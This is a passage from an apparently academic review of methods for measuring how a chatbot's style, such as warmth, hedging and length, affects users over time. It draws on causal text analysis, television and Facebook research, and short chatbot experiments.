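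Style control is useful for ranking, but it doesn't isolate style. A reply may be longer because it includes a step that the other reply left out, and the regression treats that step the same as padding. It therefore removes some credit for content along with the credit for length. The original version also didn't control for tone, so a model could still gain votes through flattery. A vote records a preference at one moment, so it can't show whether the voter writes or thinks differently afterwards.

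### Texts as treatments

A regression of this kind adjusts only for features that researchers chose to measure. Imai and Nakamura propose a way to adjust for the rest. In their example experiment, voters rated biographies of political candidates from 0 to 100, and the aim is to estimate how much a military background raises the rating. Candidates with military service may also differ in education, family or the length of their biography, and nobody can list every such difference in advance.

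Their method starts by having an open language model write the biographies, or repeat existing ones word for word. The researchers save the model's internal representation of each text, which for the version of Llama 3 they used is a list of 4,096 numbers. A neural network then compresses that list into a summary of whatever else in the text helps to predict the ratings. Finally, the researchers compare biographies with and without military service whose summaries are similar. If *T* marks the feature of interest and *U* stands for everything else in the text that affects readers, the target is

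$$\tau = E[\,Y(1,U) - Y(0,U)\,]$$

The compression is essential because the full list of numbers determines the text, including whether it mentions military service. Two texts with identical full lists could never differ on that point, so there would be nothing to compare.

On the real ratings, the method estimated the effect of military service at 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods gave −4.3 and 45.7 on the same data. The first estimate is by far the most believable, though nobody knows the true effect. Simulations give better evidence because the true effect is known. In simulations, the method worked well as long as the feature of interest could vary separately from the others. When that feature shared most of its key words with another influential topic, all the methods, including the new one, did badly.

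Applied to chatbots, the condition is that each style must be possible for each content:

$$0 < P(\text{warm} \mid \text{content} = u) < 1 \quad \text{for every } u$$

If a chatbot only ever gives bad news gently, its logs contain no blunt bad news for comparison, and statistical adjustment cannot make up for its absence. Researchers can check for this problem by estimating the probability of a warm style for each text and seeing whether many values are close to 0 or 1. Imai and Nakamura also suggest a more direct test of separability, in which a person or a model edits only the feature of interest and new readers rate the results. If separability holds, the estimated effect should stay about the same. An experiment avoids the problem of missing combinations because researchers can write them.

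Wibisono and Wang start instead without knowing which feature matters. Their example is a university teacher who wants a course description to attract more students. The teacher can't turn a statistics course into a chemistry course, so the subject counts as content, and whatever the teacher can change counts as style. Their algorithm searches the style for the feature with the largest effect on enrolment. In one test, they used real online comments but generated the outcomes so that formal comments scored higher, and the algorithm largely recovered formality. Its contrast between high- and low-scoring comments was 1.4, compared with 2.0 for a perfect split by formality and 0.24 for the best split by topic. The approach could help identify which of a chatbot's habits affect people. But it can mislead if formal texts tend to be longer, because the estimate then combines the effects of formality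 and length.

The same problem arises on the outcome side, since a year with a warm chatbot could change people's emails in ways that no word list covers. In Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, the researcher searches over scoring functions *g*, each of which gives a text a score between 0 and 1, for the one with the largest average difference between the texts people would write with and without the treatment:

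$$\theta(g) = E[\,g(Y(1)) - g(Y(0))\,]$$

If the numbers that represent the emails mix style with subject, the search may find that people with a warm chatbot write more about their families, which is a difference in subject, not style. A search for the largest difference will also find one by chance, so the feature it selects needs to be tested on new emails.

### When style changes the conversation

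All these methods treat a text as finished before anybody reads it. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, instead treat it as a sequence of segments, in which a feature of one sentence may influence the sentences after it. They reanalysed an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, in which people read randomly assembled arguments and rated their support from 0 to 100. The argument of interest was a past US commitment to Hong Kong. Everybody who read three sentences had seen it, which left nobody to compare them with, so the reanalysis used the 2,085 people who read two. The argument shifted support noticeably when it came first and much less when it came second.

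A comparison of long texts that always have a feature with texts that never do would rest on very few examples. Nakamura and Imai instead estimate what would happen if the odds of the feature rose by a factor δ. If its current probability is *p*, the new one is

$$q = \frac{\delta p}{\delta p + 1 - p}$$

For example, if 20% of a chatbot's replies are warm, doubling the odds of warmth raises that share to 33%. Multiplying the odds seems a sensible way to define a change of dose over many replies, since few chatbots are always warm or never warm.

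The method does not yet cover months of chatting. The researchers assign a complete text and the reader reacts once, at the end, whereas a chatbot user reacts after every reply and decides what to ask next. If a user mentions a sore knee, a warm answer may lead them to describe how lonely they have been since they stopped playing football, while a curt one may lead them to close the window. The two conversations then differ in content after one turn, even though the first replies gave identical advice.

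Researchers who try to restore the balance by comparing only people who went on to have similar conversations can create a difference where none exists. Suppose half of the users are lonely, that lonely users score 4 on a wellbeing scale and the others score 6, and that the chatbot's style affects nobody's wellbeing. Everybody confides in the warm chatbot, so the average score among those who confide is 5. Only the lonely users confide in the curt chatbot, so the average there is 4. A researcher who compared the two groups of confiders would wrongly conclude that the warm style raised wellbeing by one point. Random assignment made the original groups alike, but the researcher then selected people by whether they confided, which the style had changed.

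It helps to separate two quantities. Write *C*(warm) for all the content that arises when the chatbot is warm, including the content that arises because of what users choose to ask. Then

$$\text{total effect} = E[Y(\text{warm}, C(\text{warm}))] - E[Y(\text{curt}, C(\text{curt}))]$$

$$\text{direct effect} = E[Y(\text{warm}, c)] - E[Y(\text{curt}, c)]$$

A company needs to know the total effect before it makes its chatbot warmer, because the warmer tone will come with extra confiding and possibly extra errors. A trial can estimate this effect by randomly assigning people to a style and letting them chat freely. The direct effect is the effect of style when content is held fixed at some *c*, so it shows whether style alone changes people. It may depend on *c*, since warmth could matter a lot in a reply about a bereavement and hardly at all in a recipe.

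A style's total effect can differ widely from its direct effect. A warm tone might increase users' trust while the errors that come with it reduce that trust, leaving a total effect near zero. To estimate the direct effect over months, researchers would have to control the content throughout, for instance by sending everyone the same daily messages in one of two styles. This rules out free conversation, which is probably where much of a chatbot's influence lies. One trial lasting several weeks varied content instead, holding tone fixed while changing how much the chatbot affirmed its users.

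Some features of style cannot be changed without also changing content. Nakamura and Imai give the example of a passage's ideological orientation. Changing it means changing the arguments and framing too, so those changes are part of the treatment. Warmth may be partly like this. A study could give the same facts in a warm reply and a curt one, but "It's lovely that you want to help him" expresses a judgement, and a warm reply might no longer seem warm without any such judgements.

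### Whether hedging is content

The same objection is stronger for hedging, because the degree of belief a hedge expresses is part of the claim. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time when it writes "probably", deleting the word turns an honest estimate into an overstatement. On this view, an experiment that adds or removes hedges from a chatbot's answers also changes their content.

Researchers can test how much the hedges in a particular pair of replies affect content by asking readers of each version how likely the claim is to be correct. If readers of one version answer 95% and readers of the other answer 70%, the hedges carry content. But if the question is how long a boiled egg keeps, readers might give about 70% to both "Probably a week" and "I'd say it's probably around a week, though of course I can't be completely sure," in which case the two replies differ in style. Wibisono and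 Wang report similar disagreement about sentiment, which other researchers usually class as style, although switching from praise to criticism can change what a text conveys. Wibisono and Wang let the definition depend on the application.

The objection therefore holds against any study that simply deletes hedges and calls the result an effect of style, but not against one that keeps the implied probability constant and varies how many words express it. How much this matters depends on what researchers measure. If they measure trust in the chatbot, even a small shift in implied probability could explain the whole result. If they count hedges in people's own emails a year later, they can learn whether the habit has spread without first settling whether people copied the chatbot's wording or became less certain.

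## Lessons from television and social media research

Television raised much the same problem in the 1970s. Nearly every American household had a set, so researchers had almost no one to use as a comparison group. The concern was the effect of years of viewing, since a single programme seemed unlikely to change anyone much. Researchers who tried to measure that effect developed a few good designs, but they also made mistakes that would be easy to repeat with chatbots.

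### Heavy and light viewers

George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed the best-known approach, cultivation theory, in *Living with Television* (1976). American television drama contained far more violence than American life, and they reasoned that people who watched a lot of it would come to think the real world was more violent than it is. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, most earlier researchers had asked whether individual messages or genres changed an audience, whereas cultivation researchers studied television as a whole. Chatbot style needs a similar approach because it is present in replies on every subject.

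Cultivation researchers used surveys in which each question had a "television answer", closer to the world of TV drama, and a more accurate one. If 50% of heavy viewers and 40% of light viewers in a hypothetical survey overestimated their chance of meeting violence in a given week, the gap between them, called the "cultivation differential", would be ten percentage points. In *Cultivation Theory and Research*, Potter (1994) words the theory's central proposition as a prediction about viewers who "say they are exposed to greater amounts of television", but people may misreport how much they watch.

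The differences were small. Morgan and Shanahan's *Two Decades of Cultivation Research* pooled 20 years of findings and found an average correlation of 0.09, and later estimates are also about 0.1. A correlation of 0.09 is roughly equivalent to a *d* of 0.18. About 1,000 people are enough to detect it, and many national surveys have more than that. Cultivation researchers could therefore find the correlation without much trouble, but they had more difficulty explaining it.

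The sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed some of the same national survey data in 1980. Gerbner's team had mostly controlled for one characteristic at a time, such as age or education. When Hirsch controlled for several at once, the relationship largely disappeared. He also found that people who watched no television were in some respects more fearful than light viewers, the reverse of what the theory predicts. A year earlier, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald had identified neighbourhood crime as a likely confounder in Toronto. People in high-crime neighbourhoods watched more television and were more afraid, and the overall link between viewing and fear disappeared once the researchers controlled for local crime.

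Gerbner and his colleagues replied that non-viewers were few and unusual, and that an average effect near zero could hide effects in opposite directions. They called one such pattern mainstreaming. Suppose 30% of one social group and 60% of another give the television answer among light viewers, but 45% of both groups do among heavy viewers. If the groups are the same size, the average is 45% for both light and heavy viewers, even though the difference between the groups disappears among heavy viewers. Groups would converge in a similar way if their style homogenized.

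That reply was reasonable, but if television can make one group more fearful, another less fearful and leave a third unchanged, almost any result fits the theory. Chatbot researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the chatbot's style first. If it hedges half of its sentences, users who hedge 10% of theirs should come to hedge more, and users who hedge 70% should come to hedge less. If they don't, the prediction is wrong. Researchers would still need a comparison group, because people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time anyway.

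### Following the same people

A single survey can't show whether television makes people fearful or fearful people stay in and watch television. Panel surveys question the same people several times, which at least establishes what came first. For years the standard analysis was the cross-lagged panel model. If *x* is a person's chatbot use and *y* is how much they hedge, it estimates

$$y_{i,t} = a\,y_{i,t-1} + b\,x_{i,t-1} + e_{i,t}$$

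along with a matching equation for *x*. A positive *b* means that people who used chatbots more at one survey hedged more at the next than their earlier hedging would predict. Researchers often took this as evidence that *x* influences *y*.

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, used simulations to show that the model can produce spurious results when people have stable differences. It is easy to see why with made-up numbers. Suppose half of the variation in both chatbot use and hedging comes from permanent differences between people, these permanent parts correlate at 0.5, and everything else is random. Neither affects the other. Each measure then correlates at 0.5 with itself over time and at 0.25 with the other measure, and with both on a standard scale the equation gives

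$$b = \frac{0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.25}{1 - 0.25^2} \approx 0.13$$

The same calculation in the other direction also gives 0.13. A researcher would wrongly conclude both that chatbots make people hedge and that hedging makes people use chatbots. The error arises because a single survey measures a person's usual hedging imprecisely, so their chatbot use still helps predict it.

Hamaker and colleagues' alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, splits every measurement into three parts:

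$$y_{i,t} = \mu_t + B_i + w_{i,t}$$

Here μ is the average of the whole sample at that survey, *B* is the person's lasting difference from the average, and *w* is their temporary departure from their own usual level. The model estimates lagged effects only among the *w*s, to test whether a person who uses chatbots more than usual at one survey hedges more than usual at the next. In the made-up example, the model correctly shows no such effect. It normally requires at least three surveys.

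*Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (2026) describes controlling for differences between people and capturing change within them as key to causal inference from longitudinal data. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* responds to those who still defend the older model. The newer model is safer, but it has a serious drawback for slow effects. If someone took up a chatbot two years before the first survey and has hedged more ever since, their extra hedging is the same at every survey, so the model counts it in *B*, as though they had always written that way. The model also can't rule out that a change such as a new job led someone both to use chatbots more and to write more cautiously.

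A panel surveyed every six months would miss an effect that fades within weeks, even if the effect were large while it lasted.

All of this assumes that researchers know how much people use the medium. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (2021), Douglas Parry and colleagues drew on 106 effect sizes and found an average correlation of only 0.38 between reported and logged use. If the true correlation between chatbot use and hedging were 0.10 and the reporting errors were random, self-reports would show a correlation of about 0.04. Detecting this weaker correlation would take about 5,400 people instead of 800.

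Systematic errors in self-reported use are worse than random ones. If people who feel bad about their chatbot use also exaggerate it, a survey will show a link between heavy use and low mood even where none exists. Chatbot researchers can often avoid this problem because providers keep logs and some let users download their own. But chat logs don't include the AI-written emails and search summaries that people read elsewhere.

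### Places that got television late

*The Impact of Television* (1986) reports a study of a small Canadian town that had no television until 1973 because its valley blocked the signal. Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues learned that a transmitter would soon bring television to the town, which they called Notel, and studied it just before television arrived and again two years later. They compared it with Unitel, a similar town with one channel, and Multitel, which also received American networks.

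Before television, Notel's children did better than those in the other towns on a test that asked them to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Two years later, that advantage was gone. Observers also tracked 45 young children at play across the three towns. Physical aggression rose by about 160% in Notel and did not change significantly in the other two towns.

The before-and-after comparison is much stronger than a survey of heavy and light viewers, because Notel's residents did not choose when the signal would reach them. Its weakness is that only one town got television. Testing more children there would measure Notel's change more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was television, a new teacher or something else that happened during those two years.

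A far larger example comes from Brazil, where one network, Rede Globo, has an effective monopoly on the country's hugely popular soap operas, or novelas. In its evening novelas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. Brazil's fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) tested whether the novelas had contributed to the fall, using the fact that Globo's signal reached different areas in different years.

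In the 2008 working paper, La Ferrara and colleagues report that Globo's signal covered 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. After adjusting only for the national trend, they found that women in covered areas had 0.3 fewer children on average. But Globo had reached the most developed areas first, and families there were already smaller. The researchers then compared each area with itself over time and adjusted for changes in age, education, wealth, marriage and health care. This reduced the difference to 0.03 children, against an average of 2.67. If the adjusted figure is right, Globo did not cause the other nine-tenths of the original gap.

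In records of individual women from 1979 to 1991, Globo coverage also lowered the chance of giving birth in a given year by about 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 9%. Two extra years of schooling for the woman had a similar effect. The chance fell by 8% of its average among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11% among those aged 35 to 44, with no clear change among women under 25. This fits what demographers already knew about Brazil, where women were mainly stopping childbearing earlier rather than starting later.

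Several checks make confounding less likely. Fertility did not fall in the years before Globo arrived, and neither its future arrival nor its presence in a neighbouring area predicted local births. SBT, the second-largest commercial network, relied on imported shows and had no significant effect on fertility, so the programmes seem to have mattered as well as television itself. Parents in Globo areas were also more likely to name children after novela characters. Births dropped as soon as the signal arrived, which is surprisingly fast for a change in ideals about family size. The yearly birth rate then stayed at about the same lower level, so the effect on family size could add up even if the influence on viewers did not grow.

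The study doesn't separate style from content, since small families are part of a story's content. Its main lesson for study design is that researchers can make thousands of comparisons when a medium spreads in stages, rather than the single comparison they had with Notel. To do this, they need data from before the medium arrives.

### *EastEnders* and the Glasgow accent

None of these studies measured how people speak. Linguists long doubted that television had much influence on pronunciation, partly because regional dialects had survived decades of national broadcasting. Then features of London speech began to appear in the accents of teenagers who rarely left Glasgow. They said "fink" for "think" (TH-fronting), "bruvver" for "brother" (DH-fronting) and something like "miwk" for "milk" (L-vocalisation). One obvious possible cause was *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in east London that drew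 about 18 million viewers, nearly a third of the UK population.

In *Television can also be a factor in language change*, Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues (2013) reported the main results of a project that tested whether television affects how people speak. In 2003, they recorded 36 working-class adolescents and 12 adults from one inner-city district. Each read a list of words aloud and then chatted with a friend while the fieldworker waited outside. Questionnaires covered television, friends, school, travel and relatives in England.

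Adolescents used "f" for "th" far more often than adults, according to a handout, *Some data on television as a factor in accent change* (Stuart-Smith, 2007). When reading the list, the adolescent groups did so in 46% to 66% of cases and the adults in 1% or less. In conversation, the adolescent groups did so in 22% to 55% of cases and the adults in 1% to 2%.

The researchers then looked for what predicted adolescents' use of the London forms. Position in the word was the strongest predictor, followed by social habits associated with local street style, such as going out at weekends and disliking school, and then by a strong attachment to *EastEnders*. Contact with friends and relatives in England was a weaker predictor. In the handout's regression for the word list, having *EastEnders* as a favourite programme multiplied the odds of "f" by 2.4. A speaker who would otherwise use "f" 40% of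 the time would use it about 62% of the time.

Hours of viewing did not predict the accent in the same way. General exposure to television had negative links with some of the London forms. For TH-fronting in conversation, watching *EastEnders* also had a negative link, although naming it as a favourite programme had a positive one. People's involvement with the programme seemed to be what mattered. A study that counted only minutes with a chatbot could miss this difference, treating someone who pastes in spreadsheets all day the same as someone who talks to it every evening about their life.

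The evidence is weaker than an odds ratio of 2.4 suggests. That regression used 756 spoken words, but they came from a few dozen adolescents, and the data on favourite programmes had only one value per adolescent. The researchers also narrowed down a large pool of possible predictors, which makes chance findings more likely. For DH-fronting, one boy used the London form about 80% of the time, while others averaged around 10%. *Bridging the gap(s)* (Stuart-Smith, 2017) reports that the link with television disappeared when the researchers left him out.

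A follow-up a year later also raises doubts. The project's final report to its funder, *Contributory factors in accent change in adolescents*, describes initial regressions on new recordings of 23 adolescents. TH-fronting was now negatively linked to having *EastEnders* as a favourite programme and positively linked only to liking two other London shows. These regressions left out the other social factors, so they are not a fair replication. But many of the adolescents had also changed their answers about their favourite programme within a year, so those answers are an unreliable measure of a long-term influence.

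Even a reliable correlation would not establish the cause. The funder's report acknowledges that adolescents who already liked to sound a certain way may have been drawn to London dramas. The lecture slides *Medien und Sprachwandel* (2007) quote two linguists, Naro and Scherre, who found a similar correlation between media use and standard grammar in Brazil. They suspected a third factor, such as a person's general attitude to the surrounding society. The Glasgow team made such an explanation less plausible by including programmes from northern England and abroad as controls. Attachment to these programmes was either unrelated or negatively related to use of the London forms, so a general liking for television is unlikely to explain the result.

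The project was more successful at ruling out explanations of how television might influence speech. Among the adolescents, the heaviest viewers of *EastEnders* liked a recording of a London accent less, which counts against the idea that popular programmes make viewers fond of the accent. The evidence also counts against deliberate imitation. When asked to speak like an *EastEnders* actor, the boys changed their pitch and voice quality but mostly failed to reproduce the consonants, and only one participant identified the actor as a Londoner.

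The sounds did not come with borrowed phrases either. In the 18 conversations that Stuart-Smith analysed, 13 of the 36 adolescents never mentioned television, and none used a catchphrase from it. The adolescents even used "f" for "th" more than several *EastEnders* characters did, so they can't simply have been copying the characters.

Stuart-Smith concludes that television speeds up changes that are already under way. The London forms had appeared occasionally in Glasgow since the 1950s and had become associated with tough, streetwise youth. Involvement with *EastEnders* may have strengthened that association, while the adolescents used the sounds for their own purposes. Glasgow vowels, which were not moving towards London's, showed no link with television. If chatbots work this way, their influence will be hard to distinguish from changes that would have happened anyway, and researchers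 will need good records of the language from before chatbots.

The speech setting also made a difference. DH-fronting appeared only in word lists in the 1997 recordings, and in 2003 its links with television were stronger in word lists than in conversation. The adolescents laughed as they read the list and seemed to be performing for the fieldworker. A study that recorded only casual speech, where linguists usually expect to find the most natural language, would have missed the early stage of this change.

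The team also ran a small experiment disguised as a television quiz show. Half of the adolescents watched clips from London programmes and half watched clips from Glaswegian ones, then described what should happen next. Most consonants stayed the same, but three participants used more of the "miwk" pronunciation after the London clips, and three girls used less of it after the Glaswegian clips. Stuart-Smith treats these results as only indicative because the examples were so few. In the University of Glasgow statement *Watching television can be a factor in accent change*, the researchers called for bigger samples and work on other media.

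Peter Trudgill, a linguist who has studied how accents spread, was unpersuaded, arguing that new pronunciations spread through conversation and that "one does not interact verbally with the TV." Sayers replied in *Model answers* that involvement with characters on screen can be mentally similar in some ways to dealing with a real person. Trudgill's doubts seem justified for the Glasgow data, which are too few and too unstable to establish that television had an effect. However, the data do show that a link is possible where linguists had assumed there was none.

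### Experiments on Facebook

Unlike television researchers, social media companies could change what individual users saw. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Comparison groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

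The researchers then counted emotional words in users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effect was only *d* = 0.02, but with about 155,000 people per group, the experiment was easily large enough to detect it.

This is one of the few experiments to show that what people read can alter the tone of what they write, but it does not separate the effect of tone from that of subject. A post about a funeral differs from a post about a wedding in both, so hiding either one changes the subjects users read about as well as the tone. Users might also have repeated words they read without feeling any different. The researchers measured only the week of the experiment, so nobody knows how much of the effect lasted beyond it.

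The public argument was mostly about consent. Facebook had not told users about the experiment or let them opt out. The paper treated their acceptance of the company's data policy as consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment itself. After the outcry, the journal published a statement of concern about informed consent and the lack of an opt-out.

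For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to give up the site for four weeks. Among the 61% who would accept less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day and raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. Those who deactivated knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. Some weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the Facebook app about 22% less than the comparison group.

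The effects were far smaller than the correlations in earlier research implied, much as the gap in Brazil shrank after adjustment. A later, much larger trial before the 2020 election included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Compared with leaving for one week, leaving for six weeks improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users.

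Trials that pay people to leave Facebook give credible estimates of the effect of the whole platform, but participants lose its news, arguments, advertisements and birthday reminders all at once. Paying people to give up chatbots would similarly combine the effects of style and content. The trials also miss any spillover from friends who stayed.

### A medium that replies

Trudgill's objection to television does not apply to chatbots, because people converse with them. That makes accommodation at least possible, although *Mind the Style* found little of it in short, practical chats. Not every kind of change is equally likely, though. Sayers (2014) describes a distinction linguists draw between "off the shelf" changes, which spread easily, and "under the counter" changes, such as shifts in a whole vowel system, which need prolonged contact in social networks. Words and stock phrases seem closer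 to the first kind. Typed replies have no accent, so the Glasgow study is a closer precedent for voice chatbots than for text chatbots.

Every viewer of *EastEnders* heard the same lines, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, and its style may too. If warm users get warm replies, their style and the chatbot's will match even if the chatbot has not influenced them. A panel study would therefore have to record the replies each person received as well as the time they spent using the chatbot. Adaptation also weakens the main assumption of cultivation research, that heavy users have all absorbed much the same message.

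On the other hand, chatbots have few providers, which makes that assumption more reasonable. The figures in Pew's 2026 survey imply that roughly nine in ten American chatbot users had used ChatGPT, so its style could reach a large share of the population at once. Researchers can't easily repeat the Brazilian comparison, because people didn't have to wait years for chatbots to reach their area, as they did for television. But a provider can change its default style for only some users, as Facebook did with its feeds. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation, and users would need a real chance to refuse.

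## Single-session experiments and what they miss

Researchers can run single-session experiments without a provider's help. They can set up their own chatbot, choose its style, randomly assign participants to a version and measure the result immediately. Such experiments provide some of the clearest evidence that a chatbot's wording can change a person's own, but they are poor at detecting changes that take months.

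### Picking up a chatbot's words

Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on word choice with 496 people, who played a picture game with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw six pictures and questioned the chatbot to work out which one it was describing. With each participant, the chatbot used only one word from certain pairs of synonyms. For example, it wrote "mug" to some participants and "cup" to others, even when the participant used the other word. Each participant met nine such words (three nouns, three verbs and three adjectives), each in four rounds. After guessing, participants learned the right answer and described that picture aloud.

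They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. Next, with no chatbot present, they described three new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. Finally, they chose which of two synonyms they preferred for each of nine more pictures.

| Stage | Used a word the chatbot had used | Used a word when the chatbot had used its synonym | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% | 44 |
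| New pictures, after the puzzles | 58% | 23% | 36 (before rounding) |
| Forced choice | 63% | 37% | 26 |

The experiment randomly assigned which word each participant encountered, so the chatbot almost certainly caused these gaps. It also changed almost nothing but style, since "mug" and "cup" name the same object in the same picture. When asked whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, only 15 participants (3%) had spotted the pattern, so deliberate imitation is an unlikely explanation.

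Yakura and colleagues interpret the result as entrenchment in long-term memory, but the delay was only a few minutes. The gap fell from 44 points to 36, so about 82% of it remained after the puzzles. If it kept shrinking at that rate every three minutes, less than one point would remain after an hour. Forgetting usually slows over time, though, and the new pictures may have caused some of the fall. The result is consistent with a habit that lasts for weeks or one that disappears within hours.

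Participants may also have reused words because those words had worked in the game. The forced choice better reflects their own preferences, and it showed a smaller gap.

### A manner that users did not copy

*Mind the Style* had a different result. Its 470 participants had up to eight minutes to find their embassy on a map, imagining that they had arrived in a strange city without their phone or documents. Of these, 155 could ask a friendly chatbot for directions, 157 could ask a direct one, and 158 followed written instructions. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and described the same route.

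People were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot, rating their conversations about 102 on average on a scale from 19 to 133, against 96 for the direct version (*d* = 0.36). With the friendly chatbot, 76% found the embassy, against 62% with the direct one, although the group with written instructions did best. Tone may not explain the whole difference in success between the chatbots. The friendly chatbot's system prompt told it to repeat the directions patiently if the user got confused, while the direct one's told it not to suggest any clarification.

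The users' messages hardly changed in length, positive vocabulary or overall style. Users' word use did correlate with the chatbot's in 15 of 37 categories, including numbers. But the researchers had randomly assigned only the tone, so either side could have influenced the other. For example, a user who asks "Is it four blocks?" will probably get a reply with a number in it.

Both experiments can be right, because naming an object differs from adopting a manner. Anyone describing a picture of a mug has to call it something, and Yakura and colleagues chose pairs of familiar words that were similar in formality, so participants could easily use the chatbot's word. But people can ask where the church is without being warm. A user who began to write "Thank you so much, that's wonderful!" would be adopting a different way of dealing with others, and might see no point in doing so with a machine.

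The participants' roles also differed. In the picture game, people and the chatbot both described pictures. In the map task, the chatbot gave directions and people asked for them, so they had little opportunity to copy how it gave directions. They might have imitated it more if the researchers had then asked them to direct somebody else to the embassy. *Mind the Style* analysed only messages from the chat, so it provides no evidence about people's unaided language afterwards.

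Finally, Yakura and colleagues counted the exact words they had manipulated, while broad measures of style average over everything in a few short messages. With about 155 people per group, *Mind the Style* could probably detect a shift of *d* = 0.3 but not one of *d* = 0.1.

### Hedging, length and confidence

Other short experiments have measured what people believe rather than how they write. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied both hedging and length. They asked 179 people to read 40 answers each from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the probability that each answer was right. In each answer, the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none, which left about nine words.

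People's confidence rose with each step in stated certainty and with each step in length, but the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hedges can be useful if they match how likely the model is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues examined this by keeping only the judgements in which the hedge happened to match the model's internal probability. They then sorted the judgements into bins *B* by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

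$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, if people are 90% confident on average about the answers in one bin and 60% of those answers are right, the gap for that bin is 0.30. The error for GPT-3.5 was 0.26 with its default explanations and 0.15 with matching hedges. The researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high certainty to get the best result from the same data. The average improvement over all the boundaries they tried was about half as large.

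The hedged explanations also differed in content. The prompt told the model to explain why it was not sure, so it supplied reasons for doubt. On one question, about two carts that collide and stick together, the right answer was A. The short "not sure" explanation cast doubt on A and ended by giving D as the correct answer. Readers who lost confidence in A after reading it were responding to more than tone. In a follow-up with 81 people, the models instead rewrote an existing explanation to sound more or less certain, and hedges that matched the model's confidence again improved people's judgements.

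Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, made a much smaller change. They showed each of 800 people a picture with a moral scenario, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict. The wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"), and much of the reasoning contained a planted error. Confident wording cut the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half of readers would have reported an error in the neutral version, about 38% would do so in the confident one. Because the analysis included reasoning with no planted error, confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors rather than worse at spotting them.

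Confident wording had no detectable effect on agreement with the verdict or on trust in the system, so a questionnaire about trust alone would have missed the change in behaviour. Results also depended on the question asked in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which tested warnings about AI health information rather than hedges inside answers. The warnings lowered trust, but people felt about as confident as before in deciding when to rely on the AI.

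Hedges can also make people less likely to accept correct information. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people's acceptance of an AI partner's mistakes fell from 59% to 34% when hedges were attached only to those mistakes. When the system chose where to hedge, it also hedged some correct contributions, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The evidence for the second drop is weaker because the drop across all correct contributions was not statistically significant.

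The evidence on length is thinner. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged 15 pieces of reasoning from GPT-5. They caught wrong answers an estimated 54% of the time when the reasoning was of medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. But only seven pieces contained errors, an average of two or three for each length, so the difference could easily come from the particular questions.

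Results from English may not carry over to other languages either. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that GPT-4o, given a few examples in its prompt, used mostly weakening expressions in Japanese and mostly strengthening ones in Mandarin. People who use the same model in these two languages might therefore see very different amounts of hedging.

A chatbot can also affect how confident people are in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, and 40 more alone. People's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. The effect was weaker when people learned immediately whether each decision was right, which they often don't in daily life. The AI gave its confidence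 as a number, so hedging words may not have the same effect.

### How a short study can miss a slow effect

The simplest problem is that one session may affect people too little to measure. *Mind the Style* describes effects of 0.25 to 0.40 as typical in earlier work on style, trust and satisfaction, but those are reactions to a chatbot the person has just used. Eight minutes with the same chatbot would presumably have far less influence on how that person writes to their sister, probably too little to detect with a few hundred participants.

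A chatbot's style can affect people one way while it is new and the opposite way later. Someone may be pleased the first time a chatbot calls their question great, but by the three-hundredth time they may find the praise insincere, and perhaps become a little more suspicious of praise from people too. Researchers who record only the first reaction would classify the style as pleasant.

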